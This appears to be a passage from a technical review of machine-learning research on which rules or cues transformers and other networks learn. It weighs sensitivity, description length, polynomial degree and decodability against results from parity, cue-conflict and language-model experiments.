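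Theorists model transformers in several ways, and a function's description length depends on which model one chooses. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, by Hahn and Rofin, shows that parity has a simple representation in RASP, a programming language designed to mirror a transformer's operations, and in circuits with majority gates. But fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates need an enormous number of gates to compute parity on long strings. Description length therefore explains transformers' failure on parity only if one measures it with these AND/OR circuits.

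Each network was trained on a single cue, so these runs can serve only as controls for a cue-conflict experiment. At forty bits, each architecture fails on one of the two rules, which would disqualify the pair. Both architectures learned both kinds of parity on strings of up to twenty bits, so a cue-conflict experiment would have to start with strings of that length. The two architectures also performed about equally on variable-length versions of sparse parity and sparse majority.

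Evidence from ordinary data is mixed. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find that transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs on film reviews. Vasudeva and colleagues did find this difference on two datasets of paired sentences, after rescaling the word representations to make the effect of noise comparable between the networks. Four networks with similar accuracy on small photographs differed widely in sensitivity. Random noise in one patch changed the answer 37 and 8 per cent of the time for two convolutional networks, and 0.5 and 0.1 per cent for two vision transformers. Networks can evidently fit the same data with rules of very different sensitivity, but none of these studies controlled for other differences between the rules.

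### Why sensitive rules are hard for transformers

Hahn and Rofin attribute the difficulty to how a transformer combines information. An attention head averages over positions, so flipping one bit in a string of n bits usually moves the average by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to turn that small change into the opposite answer. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a vector of activations by its standard deviation, which greatly magnifies small differences when the standard deviation is tiny.

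This makes the solution fragile. A slight change to the parameters makes the standard deviation larger, the magnification falls, and the network no longer responds to single bits. Hahn and Rofin prove a version of this for very long strings. Let sharpness be the average squared change in the output, coded as +1 and −1, when all the parameters receive a tiny random nudge. Then, for a transformer that is wide compared with its depth,

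sharpness ≥ average sensitivity / n,

apart from a term that becomes negligible as the network gets wider. For parity, the right-hand side is 1 at every length. Training would have to land on an isolated point, surrounded by parameters that compute something else.

They checked this by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each rule and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and for FIRST, the rule that copies the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely changed. As the theory predicts, the difficulty also disappeared when the network wrote out intermediate answers, giving the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step then depends only on the previous answer and one new bit, and sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

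Hahn and Rofin's theorem barely constrains the choice between majority and XOR, because average sensitivity divided by string length n shrinks towards zero for both rules as strings get longer. The bound strongly constrains only rules whose sensitivity grows in proportion to n. A transformer that adopted majority over XOR would contradict the claim that networks always adopt the cue with the lower average sensitivity, but not the theorem.

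Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring a preference. They generated random truth tables on ten bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings, and recorded the networks' answers on all of them. Many rules fit such a training set, and the networks learned ones less sensitive than the original table. New transformers trained on those less sensitive rules also reached flatter solutions than transformers trained on the original tables. The results do show a preference among rules that fit the training data, but a rule less sensitive than a random table is usually also more compressible and closer to linear.

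### FIRST, and which summary of sensitivity matters

The prediction that transformers can't learn FIRST, in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, rests not on average sensitivity but on the number of strings whose answer no single flip changes. The theorem covers a transformer with D activations per position, L layers and random parameters. With probability 1, once strings are long enough, the network has at least

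N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings of length N. FIRST has none, yet at a length of 100, every transformer the researchers trained on it learned it perfectly.

Putting numbers into the formula makes the exception less puzzling. For a network with 128 activations and two layers, which is within the range they trained, the exponent is 26.75. At N = 100, the formula gives about 10⁵³ strings, but only about 10³⁰ strings of that length exist. The theorem therefore can't apply to such a network until strings are more than 200 bits long.

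At practical lengths, then, average sensitivity is the better guide to FIRST, since FIRST's average of 1 is the lowest a balanced rule can have. The two summaries also rank majority and XOR differently. XOR has the lower average on fifteen-bit blocks, but only majority has any insensitive strings. The researchers conjecture that a sizeable region of parameter space computes majority, and all their transformers learned it at length 100. Experimenters who say that transformers prefer insensitive rules should specify which summary they mean, because the two predict opposite results for majority and XOR.

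### Noisy inputs and a less sensitive rival

Input noise can test whether a network learns a rule or a less sensitive approximation to it. In *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the label comes from a clean string, but each input bit then flips with probability p before the network receives it. The best guess at the label is the answer that the true rule gives most often on the clean strings that could have produced the noisy one. This smooths out isolated answers, so the best rule for noisy inputs is usually less sensitive than the true rule.

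For a random truth table on many bits, they prove that the average sensitivity of the best rule is about

(n/π) × arccos(2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)),

while the true rule's is n/2. If a fifth of the bits flip, this is 0.34n against 0.5n. Majority on an odd number of bits and parity are exceptions, because the best rule for noisy inputs is the true rule itself. Transformers recovered both from noisy data, in sparse versions, far more often than LSTMs did.

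On 3,200 random rules, transformers mostly failed to recover the true rule from noisy data, and they did worse the more its sensitivity exceeded that of the best rule for the noisy data. But the true rule also became less accurate on that data as the gap grew, so ordinary training would also have steered the models away from it for that reason.

To remove that reason, Peters and colleagues searched for a true rule that is almost as accurate as its less sensitive rival. The rule they used outputs 1 when exactly three or four of eight bits are 1, with a flip rate of 0.2. Working through the vote gives a rival that outputs 1 for two, three or four ones:

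| | True rule: 3 or 4 ones | Rival: 2, 3 or 4 ones |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy inputs | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Average sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Agreement with "four or fewer ones" | 86% | 96% |

Transformers converged towards the rival. LSTMs failed in a different way, by memorising the training data.

This is close to a cue-conflict experiment, because the two rules are almost equally predictive and one is clearly less sensitive. Description length doesn't obviously favour either, since each rule is a range of counts with two cut-offs. But linearity favours the rival, because a single cut-off on the number of ones, which is a linear rule, reproduces it almost completely (last row of the table). The rules also agree on 89 per cent of strings, so they are more like two versions of one cue than two separate cues.

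They then added a term to the training loss to counteract the preference. The abstract describes the term as a penalty on high sensitivity, but in the account of the experiment a multiple of the network's sensitivity is subtracted from the loss, which rewards sensitivity. Only a reward would push a network from the rival towards the true rule. With the multiple set within a narrow range, transformers did learn the true rule. Rewarding sensitivity can therefore change which rule a transformer learns from the same data. This doesn't show that sensitivity caused the original preference, because the reward would favour the true rule whatever the reason for that preference.

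### The lowest-degree rule that fits

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) proposed that degree determines which rule a network learns when several fit the training data. They studied training sets that leave out part of the input space, so that the rules that fit differ only on the missing part. As Hahn and Rofin describe the proposal, a network should learn the fitting rule whose degree profile has as little weight as possible on the highest degrees. A rule's degree profile lists how much squared weight its polynomial puts on terms of each degree. Abbe and colleagues proved a bias of this kind for two simplified kinds of network. For transformers, their evidence was experiments on three example functions.

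Average sensitivity is the average degree under this profile, so the two measures often agree. Whether a task with missing inputs can tell them apart depends on the rule that sets the labels. Suppose a bit a is always 1 in training and the label is the XOR of two other bits, b and c. The training data don't determine what to answer when a is 0. Two of the rules that fit are:

| Answer when a = 0 | Degree | Average sensitivity over all strings |
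|---|---|---|
| XOR of b and c | 2 | 2 |
| Always 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Ignoring a gives the lower degree, while answering 0 whenever a = 0 gives the lower average sensitivity. The second rule makes the output depend on a, but it also removes the dependence on b and c for half of the strings, which lowers the average by more than the dependence on a raises it. An experimenter could therefore separate the measures by testing strings with a = 0. A network biased toward low degree would compute the XOR of b and c on these strings, and one biased toward low average sensitivity would always output 0.

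The same design separates average sensitivity from degree much less well if the label is b. Copying b everywhere has degree 1 and average sensitivity 1. Answering 0 when a is 0 and copying b otherwise has degree 2 but the same average sensitivity. Degree therefore predicts that a network will copy b everywhere, while average sensitivity predicts no preference between the two rules, so a network that copies b is compatible with both measures.

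Hahn and Rofin offer their theorem as an explanation of the low-degree preference, but it is connected to degree only through average sensitivity. It implies that rules with a lot of weight on terms nearly as long as the string are fragile. It doesn't predict which of the two rules in the table a transformer would choose, since both depend on only three bits.

Vasudeva and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to show that very wide transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention learn lower-degree terms at least as fast as higher-degree ones. The ordering holds separately for even-degree and odd-degree terms. It therefore ranks two-bit XOR ahead of four-bit parity, but it can't rank XOR against majority, because XOR is a single term of degree 2 and the majority of an odd number of bits contains only odd-degree terms.

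## Studies that test description length and decodability

Of the four measures, only description length predicts how much training data a network needs before it drops a short, unreliable cue for a longer and more accurate one. Marty and colleagues tested this on images and found that networks switched cues at close to the predicted amounts of data. Studies of language models have used related code lengths to predict which cue a model follows. In most of this work, though, researchers compute the code length by training the same kind of network whose choice they then predict.

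### Predicting when a network switches cues

Suppose a rule takes L bits to describe, and a sender who uses it still needs ℓ bits for each label. The total for N labels is

L + N × ℓ.

A short, inaccurate rule and a long, accurate one have equal totals when

N = (difference in L) / (difference in ℓ).

Marty and colleagues used handwritten digits coloured red or green, labelled by whether the digit is 5 or higher. In their first scenario, the digit always predicts the label correctly, and the colour does so 75 per cent of the time. A network that uses only colour therefore needs 0.81 more bits to encode each label than one that uses the digit. If the digit rule were 1,000 bits longer than the colour rule, the network should switch from colour to digit at about 1,230 images.

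The second scenario adds a watermark in the rightmost column of pixels. Half the images come from an environment where red means label 1, and half from one where red means label 0, so colour alone does not predict the label. Each environment has its own set of 50 random watermark patterns, and each image carries one from its environment's set. A network that memorises all 100 patterns can identify the environment from the watermark and then use the colour to predict the label without error. The digit predicts the label only 85 per cent of the time, because the experimenters reversed 15 per cent of the labels. The theory predicts that the network will use the digit at moderate sizes and the watermark at large ones.

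To estimate L for each cue, they trained networks on images with every other cue shuffled and took the prequential code length. They measured ℓ on ordinary test images. They then trained new networks on the full images at many dataset sizes and recorded the size at which shuffling the second cue began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the first. Across all settings, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched from one cue to the other gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because each of its candidate rules uses only one of the competing solutions.

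This is an impressive fit for a theory with no adjustable constants, but part of it doesn't depend on description length. Colour's reliability ranged from 80 per cent to nearly perfect. At 80 per cent, colour loses 0.72 bits per label, and at 98 per cent it loses 0.14. The switch should therefore come about five times later at 98 per cent even if the digit rule's extra length is an arbitrary constant. Changing the number of watermark patterns from 1 to 100 per environment is a better test because it mainly changes L. More patterns should delay the switch to the watermark.

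The estimates of L are also circular, and a little algebra shows how. The theory lets the network stop at a partly learned version of a cue. The version learned from n examples has a total cost of

[loss(1) + … + loss(n) − n × loss(n)] + N × loss(n),

where the bracket is its description length. As long as n is less than N, learning from one more example saves more on the labels than it adds to the description. The cheapest version is therefore the one with n = N, and its cost is simply

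loss(1) + … + loss(N).

This assumes that a network using only one cue has the same loss on shuffled and ordinary images, which should be roughly true. A network trained on N examples should then use whichever cue gives the smaller total loss over N examples when a network is trained on that cue alone. This prediction uses only losses of the same two-layer network whose choice it predicts, so the result shows only that learning curves for single cues predict which cue the network uses when both are available.

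Marty and colleagues didn't score a rival measure, though the same curves offered an obvious one. A network might simply use the cue that predicts better at size N, in which case it would switch where the two loss curves cross, not where their totals do. Suppose colour loses 0.81 bits per label from the start, while the digit loses 1 bit per label for the first 300 images and 0.2 after that. The loss curves cross at 300 images and the totals at about 390. Two predictions this close would both correlate strongly with the observed switch sizes.

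Linearity ranks these cues in the same order. A weighted sum of pixels gives the colour exactly and can capture some information about the digit. It cannot extract any information about the label from the watermark and colour, because the label is the XOR of colour and environment.

### When both cues are always right

On a noiseless diagonal training set, ℓ is zero for both cues, so the theory predicts that the network will learn the shorter one at every dataset size except very small ones, where it may not learn a rule at all. Listing N balanced labels takes N bits, so memorising them takes fewer bits than a rule of L bits when N is less than L. Marty and colleagues call memorisation the rational solution in that range.

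The settings they list include a colour cue that is never wrong. This cue has no predicted switching point when the digit is also never wrong, so that case can't contribute to the correlation.

Partly learned cues complicate the prediction because they make errors. A network might get most majority strings right early but keep missing the close votes for a long time. Suppose its loss on majority is 1 bit per label for the first 50 examples, 0.3 bits until example 3,000, and zero after that. Majority's total is then 935 bits. If the network learns XOR suddenly after 600 examples at 1 bit each, XOR's total is 600 bits. XOR is the shorter cue, but majority has the lower running total until about 1,880 examples. The theory therefore predicts a switch from majority to XOR, even though both cues always give the right label.

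An experimenter can test this with the nine-bit majority and the XOR of two bits. The code used earlier takes 12.3 bits to specify majority and 6.7 to specify XOR, so by that measure networks should adopt XOR at every training-set size beyond a few dozen examples. Prequential lengths from the single-cue controls may well be shorter for majority. The experimenter would compute both predictions, train networks on diagonal sets ranging from a few hundred strings to tens of thousands, and record which cue they adopt at each size.

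If networks adopt majority throughout, a second experiment can measure how much shorter majority is than XOR for them. When 1 per cent of the training strings have labels that contradict majority but still agree with XOR, encoding the labels with majority takes an extra 0.081 bits per label. If the networks switch to XOR at 6,900 strings, the implied gap in length is 6,900 × 0.081, or about 560 bits, which can be compared with the gap from the learning curves. A gap of 5.6 bits based on formula length would put the switch at about 70 strings, but in this case formula length makes XOR the shorter rule.

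### Code length in pretrained language models

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked how much counter-evidence a network needs before it stops relying on an unreliable cue. They use two cues. One, the target, always gives the label, and they call the other spurious. The training data start as a diagonal set, with both cues present or both absent. They then replace between 0 and 50 per cent of the examples with ones that contain only the spurious cue and have the negative label.

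Their predictor is the ratio

code length of the spurious cue / code length of the target.

A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to learn. The researchers used Voita and Titov's block-by-block code but let every parameter of the network change during training. The result is a prequential code length for a pretrained learner, although they describe it as a measure of how extractable the cue is. A probe on frozen activations would come closer to measuring decodability.

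In a synthetic version, an LSTM without pretraining read sequences of ten numbers. The spurious cue was the presence of the number 2, which took about 0.4 kilobits to encode. The four targets were:

| Target | Code length (kilobits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| First two numbers are equal | 176 | 0.002 |
| Some two neighbours are equal | 242 | 0.001 |
| First and last numbers are equal | 398 | 0.001 |

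Counterexamples in 0.1 per cent of the data were enough to eliminate the errors when the target was the number 1, but the LSTM still made errors with counterexamples in a large share of the data when the target was the match between first and last numbers. The longest codes exceeded one bit per label because the network overfitted the small early blocks and made confident mistakes on the next ones.

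These pairs don't separate code length from the rules' own complexity. A weighted sum of token counts can detect a 2 but not a repeated number at given positions. The spurious cue is also simpler by sensitivity, because a lone 2 can be removed only by replacing that token, while replacing either of two tokens can break a match. Setting the targets against each other would be more useful, because "first equals second" and "first equals last" have the same form, the same sensitivity and equally little linear signal, but their code lengths differ by more than a factor of two. If an LSTM trained on both adopted the first, the rule-based scores couldn't explain why.

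The main experiment used 20 pairs of cues in English sentences and five models. The targets were grammatical rules, such as agreement between subject and verb. The spurious cues included sentence length, tense and the presence of certain words. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues found the lowest rate of counterexamples at which the model was almost perfect. Ratios ran from a few hundredths to about ten, and their rank correlations with the required rate were:

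| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with pretrained word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The easier the target was relative to its rival, the less counter-evidence the models needed. For some models, comparing the two cues added little. For RoBERTa, for example, the spurious cue's code length alone had a correlation of −0.73, almost the same as the correlation for the ratio of the two cues' code lengths.

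Lovering and colleagues say they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a cue. The five models saw the same sentences, so a rule had the same formula in each model, but its code length varied. But the correlations compare different pairs within one model, where harder grammatical rules may also be longer or less linear. To test causation, Lovering and colleagues suggest first training a model on an intermediate task to change how extractable a cue is, much as in the pretraining design described earlier.

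One of their pairs may already separate linearity from ease of learning. The target is a grammatical rule about missing objects. "I know who he believed" and "I know that he believed them" are grammatical, but swapping "who" and "that" makes both ungrammatical. In its basic form, the rule is an XOR of which word introduces the clause and whether the verb has an object, so no weighted sum of word counts can compute it. The spurious cue is that all the nouns are singular, which a count of plural nouns detects. The noun cue is simpler by linearity, but every model took more bits to learn it than to learn the grammatical rule, presumably because pretraining on English had already taught the models the grammar. On pairs where the target was easier to extract, T5 used the target even with no counterexamples in its training data. If that holds for this pair, linearity on the raw words predicted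 the wrong cue.

### The same test with reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with rewards instead of labels. They gave GPT-2 the openings of film reviews to continue. It earned a reward for positive text if the target cue was present in the opening and for negative text if it was absent. Another model scored how positive the text was. The table shows the tasks, their code lengths in bits, and the share of counterexamples GPT-2 needed to earn a high reward on openings with only the spurious cue:

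| Target | Spurious cue | Code lengths (target, spurious) | Ratio | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 907, 171 | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 207, 117 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film", not "movie" | The word "A" | 174, 113 | 0.65 | 1% |
| "$" after "#" | "#" | 127, 169 | 1.33 | none |
| "$" before "#" | "#" | 107, 169 | 1.58 | none |
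| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 159, 897 | 5.64 | none |

When there were no counterexamples, average reward on the two off-diagonal cells rose with the ratio. A smaller set of tasks about toxic text, with ratios from 0.29 to 3.42, gave a similar result.

The first and last rows are not fully independent, because they use the same two cues with the roles reversed. Without counterexamples, their training data are identical. If GPT-2 follows the dash, it gets a low reward in one task and a high reward in the other, so a single preference produces both ends of the trend. The cues also differ in more than code length, because detecting an even number of spaces requires computing a parity.

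The three tasks in between that use only single words or symbols are more informative. In each, both cues depend on whether a particular token appears, so the rules are about equally linear, short and sensitive. Their code lengths still differ, and the target needed counterexamples only where its code was longer than its rival's. This suggests that ease of learning matters even when the rules' own complexity is nearly constant, though the evidence comes from only three tasks. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that failed to earn a high reward when both cues were absent.

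Both studies measured code length before the model trained on the competing cues. Measuring it afterwards can give the opposite result. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, used linear probes on frozen activations to predict whether all the words of one sentence appear in another. Models often use this overlap as a shortcut for judging whether the second sentence implies the first.

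For pretrained BERT, the probe's code was 1.9 times shorter than a code using one bit per label. It was 3.2 times shorter after ordinary training and 4.9 times shorter for one model trained to avoid the shortcut, although that model's accuracy on sentences where the shortcut misleads had risen from 39 to 74 per cent. A cue can therefore become easier to decode while the model relies on it less.

### One strength for each of 37 text features

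The largest set of cue-conflict results comes from a 2026 experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Researchers defined 37 two-valued features of a passage, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, confident or hedged, and true or false. They built 663 pairs and trained on each pair in both directions, making 1,326 contests. Another language model wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes.

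They gave each feature a single strength and predicted the result of a contest from the difference:

average log-odds for feature i over feature j = s(i) − s(j).

This resembles the Bradley-Terry model but uses the size of each win as well as its direction. The researchers fitted the strengths to all pairs but one, then used them to predict the winner of the held-out pair. They were correct 92.4 per cent of the time when they fine-tuned the whole model and 96.5 per cent when they trained linear probes on the frozen model's activations. The strengths explained 74 per cent of the variance in the held-out margins with fine-tuning and 85 per cent with probes. With fine-tuning, if one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first beat the third 98.4 per cent of the time.

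For probes, this follows largely from geometry. Suppose one feature moves a passage's average activation by the vector u or −u, and the other by v or −v. On the diagonal, the two classes are centred at u + v and −(u + v), and a strongly regularised probe points roughly along u + v. A conflicting passage lies at u − v, so its score is

(u + v) · (u − v) = |u|² − |v|².

The probe follows the feature with the longer vector, and each feature's strength is the squared length of its vector. The measured activation differences accounted well for the probes' strengths. The same algebra implies that reversing the correlation between the features shouldn't matter, and for probes it rarely did.

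Fine-tuning is harder to explain, since its strengths had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with activation differences averaged over the passage. The correlation rose to 0.85 when the difference was measured at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. This result supports some version of decodability as an explanation, or at least the size of the signal in the activations. But the features that change activations most could also be the most linear or the least sensitive, and nobody has scored them on those measures.

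Two results show that a fixed score for each feature can't fully explain fine-tuning. When confident, happy passages formed one class and hedged, sad ones the other, the model learned to separate the classes by mood. When the researchers instead paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, it learned to separate them by confidence. They found several such reversals, usually between features that were correlated in the activations, but couldn't say what caused them.

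The second result is that naming a feature in the instructions usually moved the fine-tuned model towards that feature, while the activations on the passage barely changed. The passages and the rules defining the features were the same in both conditions, so a score based only on these can't explain the shift.

AI agents wrote much of the code, and the researchers did not review it in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but put the chance that the overall account is right at about 80 per cent. They worry most about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. In close contests, about 40 per cent of fine-tuning runs collapsed, giving nearly every input the same label. These runs follow neither feature, so counting them as ties would be misleading.

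These data could be reused to compare the measures, because the expensive part is complete. The strengths are the outcome needed for the regression described earlier, and the missing parts are the scores for each feature:

- Linearity: the accuracy of a classifier on word counts, trained on that feature alone.
- Decodability: the code length of a probe on the original model, which needs far less computation than the contests did.
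- Description length: a formula for the nine features that a program added or could have added exactly, such as a planted word or text in capitals. Features such as flattery have no agreed formula.
- Sensitivity: how often plausible replacements of words change the feature, using the resampling method of Hahn and colleagues.

The researchers predicted winners from word counts and were right about 67 per cent of the time. Single-cue controls also matter, because false statements were among the weakest features and this may be because a small model can't recognise them. The mechanical features offer useful contrasts too. For example, a planted "walnut" and a passage in capitals are both easy to define, but replacing one word removes the "walnut" and leaves the passage almost entirely in capitals.

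### A shorter grammar for whole sentences

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) measured the length of two competing linguistic rules without using a network's learning curve. They wrote a grammar for each rule and calculated its length in a fixed code. The rule they call hierarchical makes a verb agree with its subject, while the one they call linear makes it agree with the nearest noun before it. "Linear" here refers to word order, not weighted sums. After "my zebra by the yak", both rules give "swims". After "my zebra by the yaks", the hierarchical rule gives "swims" and the linear rule gives "swim".

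Each rule depends on whether one noun is singular or plural, so switching that noun between the two changes the rule's output. Sensitivity to the nouns therefore predicts roughly a tie between the two rules.

Their grammars generate sequences of word types, such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The code charges for the number of phrase types in the grammar, for the number of ways to expand each, and for the contents of each expansion. Ahuja and colleagues add the cost of generating the training data from the grammar, which gives the same kind of two-part total as before. They trained transformers on sentence types that both grammars allow, in a large set of 120 types and a small one of 12. In log units, where lower is better, the costs were:

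| Grammar | 120 types: grammar + data = total | 12 types: grammar + data = total |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 367 + 639 = 1,006 | 169 + 34 = 203 |
| Linear | 619 + 616 = 1,235 | 190 + 30 = 220 |
| One state (any word type can follow any other) | 58 + 2,297 = 2,355 | 51 + 121 = 172 |
| List of sentence types | 4,567 + 574 = 5,141 | 281 + 30 = 311 |

On the large set, transformers followed the hierarchical rule for the main verb almost every time, as expected from its shorter grammar. A model that always made verbs agree with the first noun would do equally well on main verbs, but it would get every verb right in only 33 per cent of sentences, far fewer than the transformers did.

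On the small set, the hierarchical grammar is again shorter than the linear one (169 to 190), and its total is also lower. But the transformers followed the hierarchical rule only about half the time, and those with two layers followed the linear rule. The transformers therefore favored the shorter of these two grammars on only one of the two datasets.

Ahuja and colleagues explain the second result by the one-state grammar, which has the lowest total on the small set and favours neither verb form. That fits an accuracy of 50 per cent, but a network that had learned this grammar would also choose the wrong verb half the time on the training sentence types. If the network gets those right, it has learned some agreement rule, and the grammar with the lowest total doesn't describe the network.

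The lengths also depend on how well someone wrote the grammars. When the researchers used a search procedure to merge redundant phrase types, the hierarchical grammar remained the shorter one on the large set, at 345 to the linear grammar's 393, but the gap shrank from 252 to 48. On the small set, the merged hierarchical grammar began to generate sentences that break the hierarchical rule, so it no longer represents that rule in the comparison. The researchers also varied the code's penalties for larger grammars and got consistent rankings. They claim only a correlation between the best grammar and the network's behaviour, and it rests on two data points, one for each dataset.

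Their strongest evidence that cue length alone isn't decisive comes from changing the training objective. They tested five objectives on tasks such as turning a statement into a question. Only language modelling, which trains the network to predict each word from the ones before it, consistently led to hierarchical answers. Networks trained to produce only the question, or only its first word, often failed to generalise hierarchically. On English questions, language modelling averaged about 75 per cent hierarchical answers, and the best result from any other objective was 60 per cent. A recurrent network showed the same contrast between predicting every word and producing only the question.

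The two rules for forming the question are the same under every objective, so a score for those rules alone predicts no change. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that phrase structure is worth encoding when a network has to predict whole sentences, because many words depend on it, and that it helps less when the network only has to choose one word. They calculated grammar lengths only for the agreement task under language modelling. To test the explanation, one would calculate the shortest description of what the network must predict under each objective, and check whether the word-order rule gives a shorter description for the objectives under which networks adopt it.
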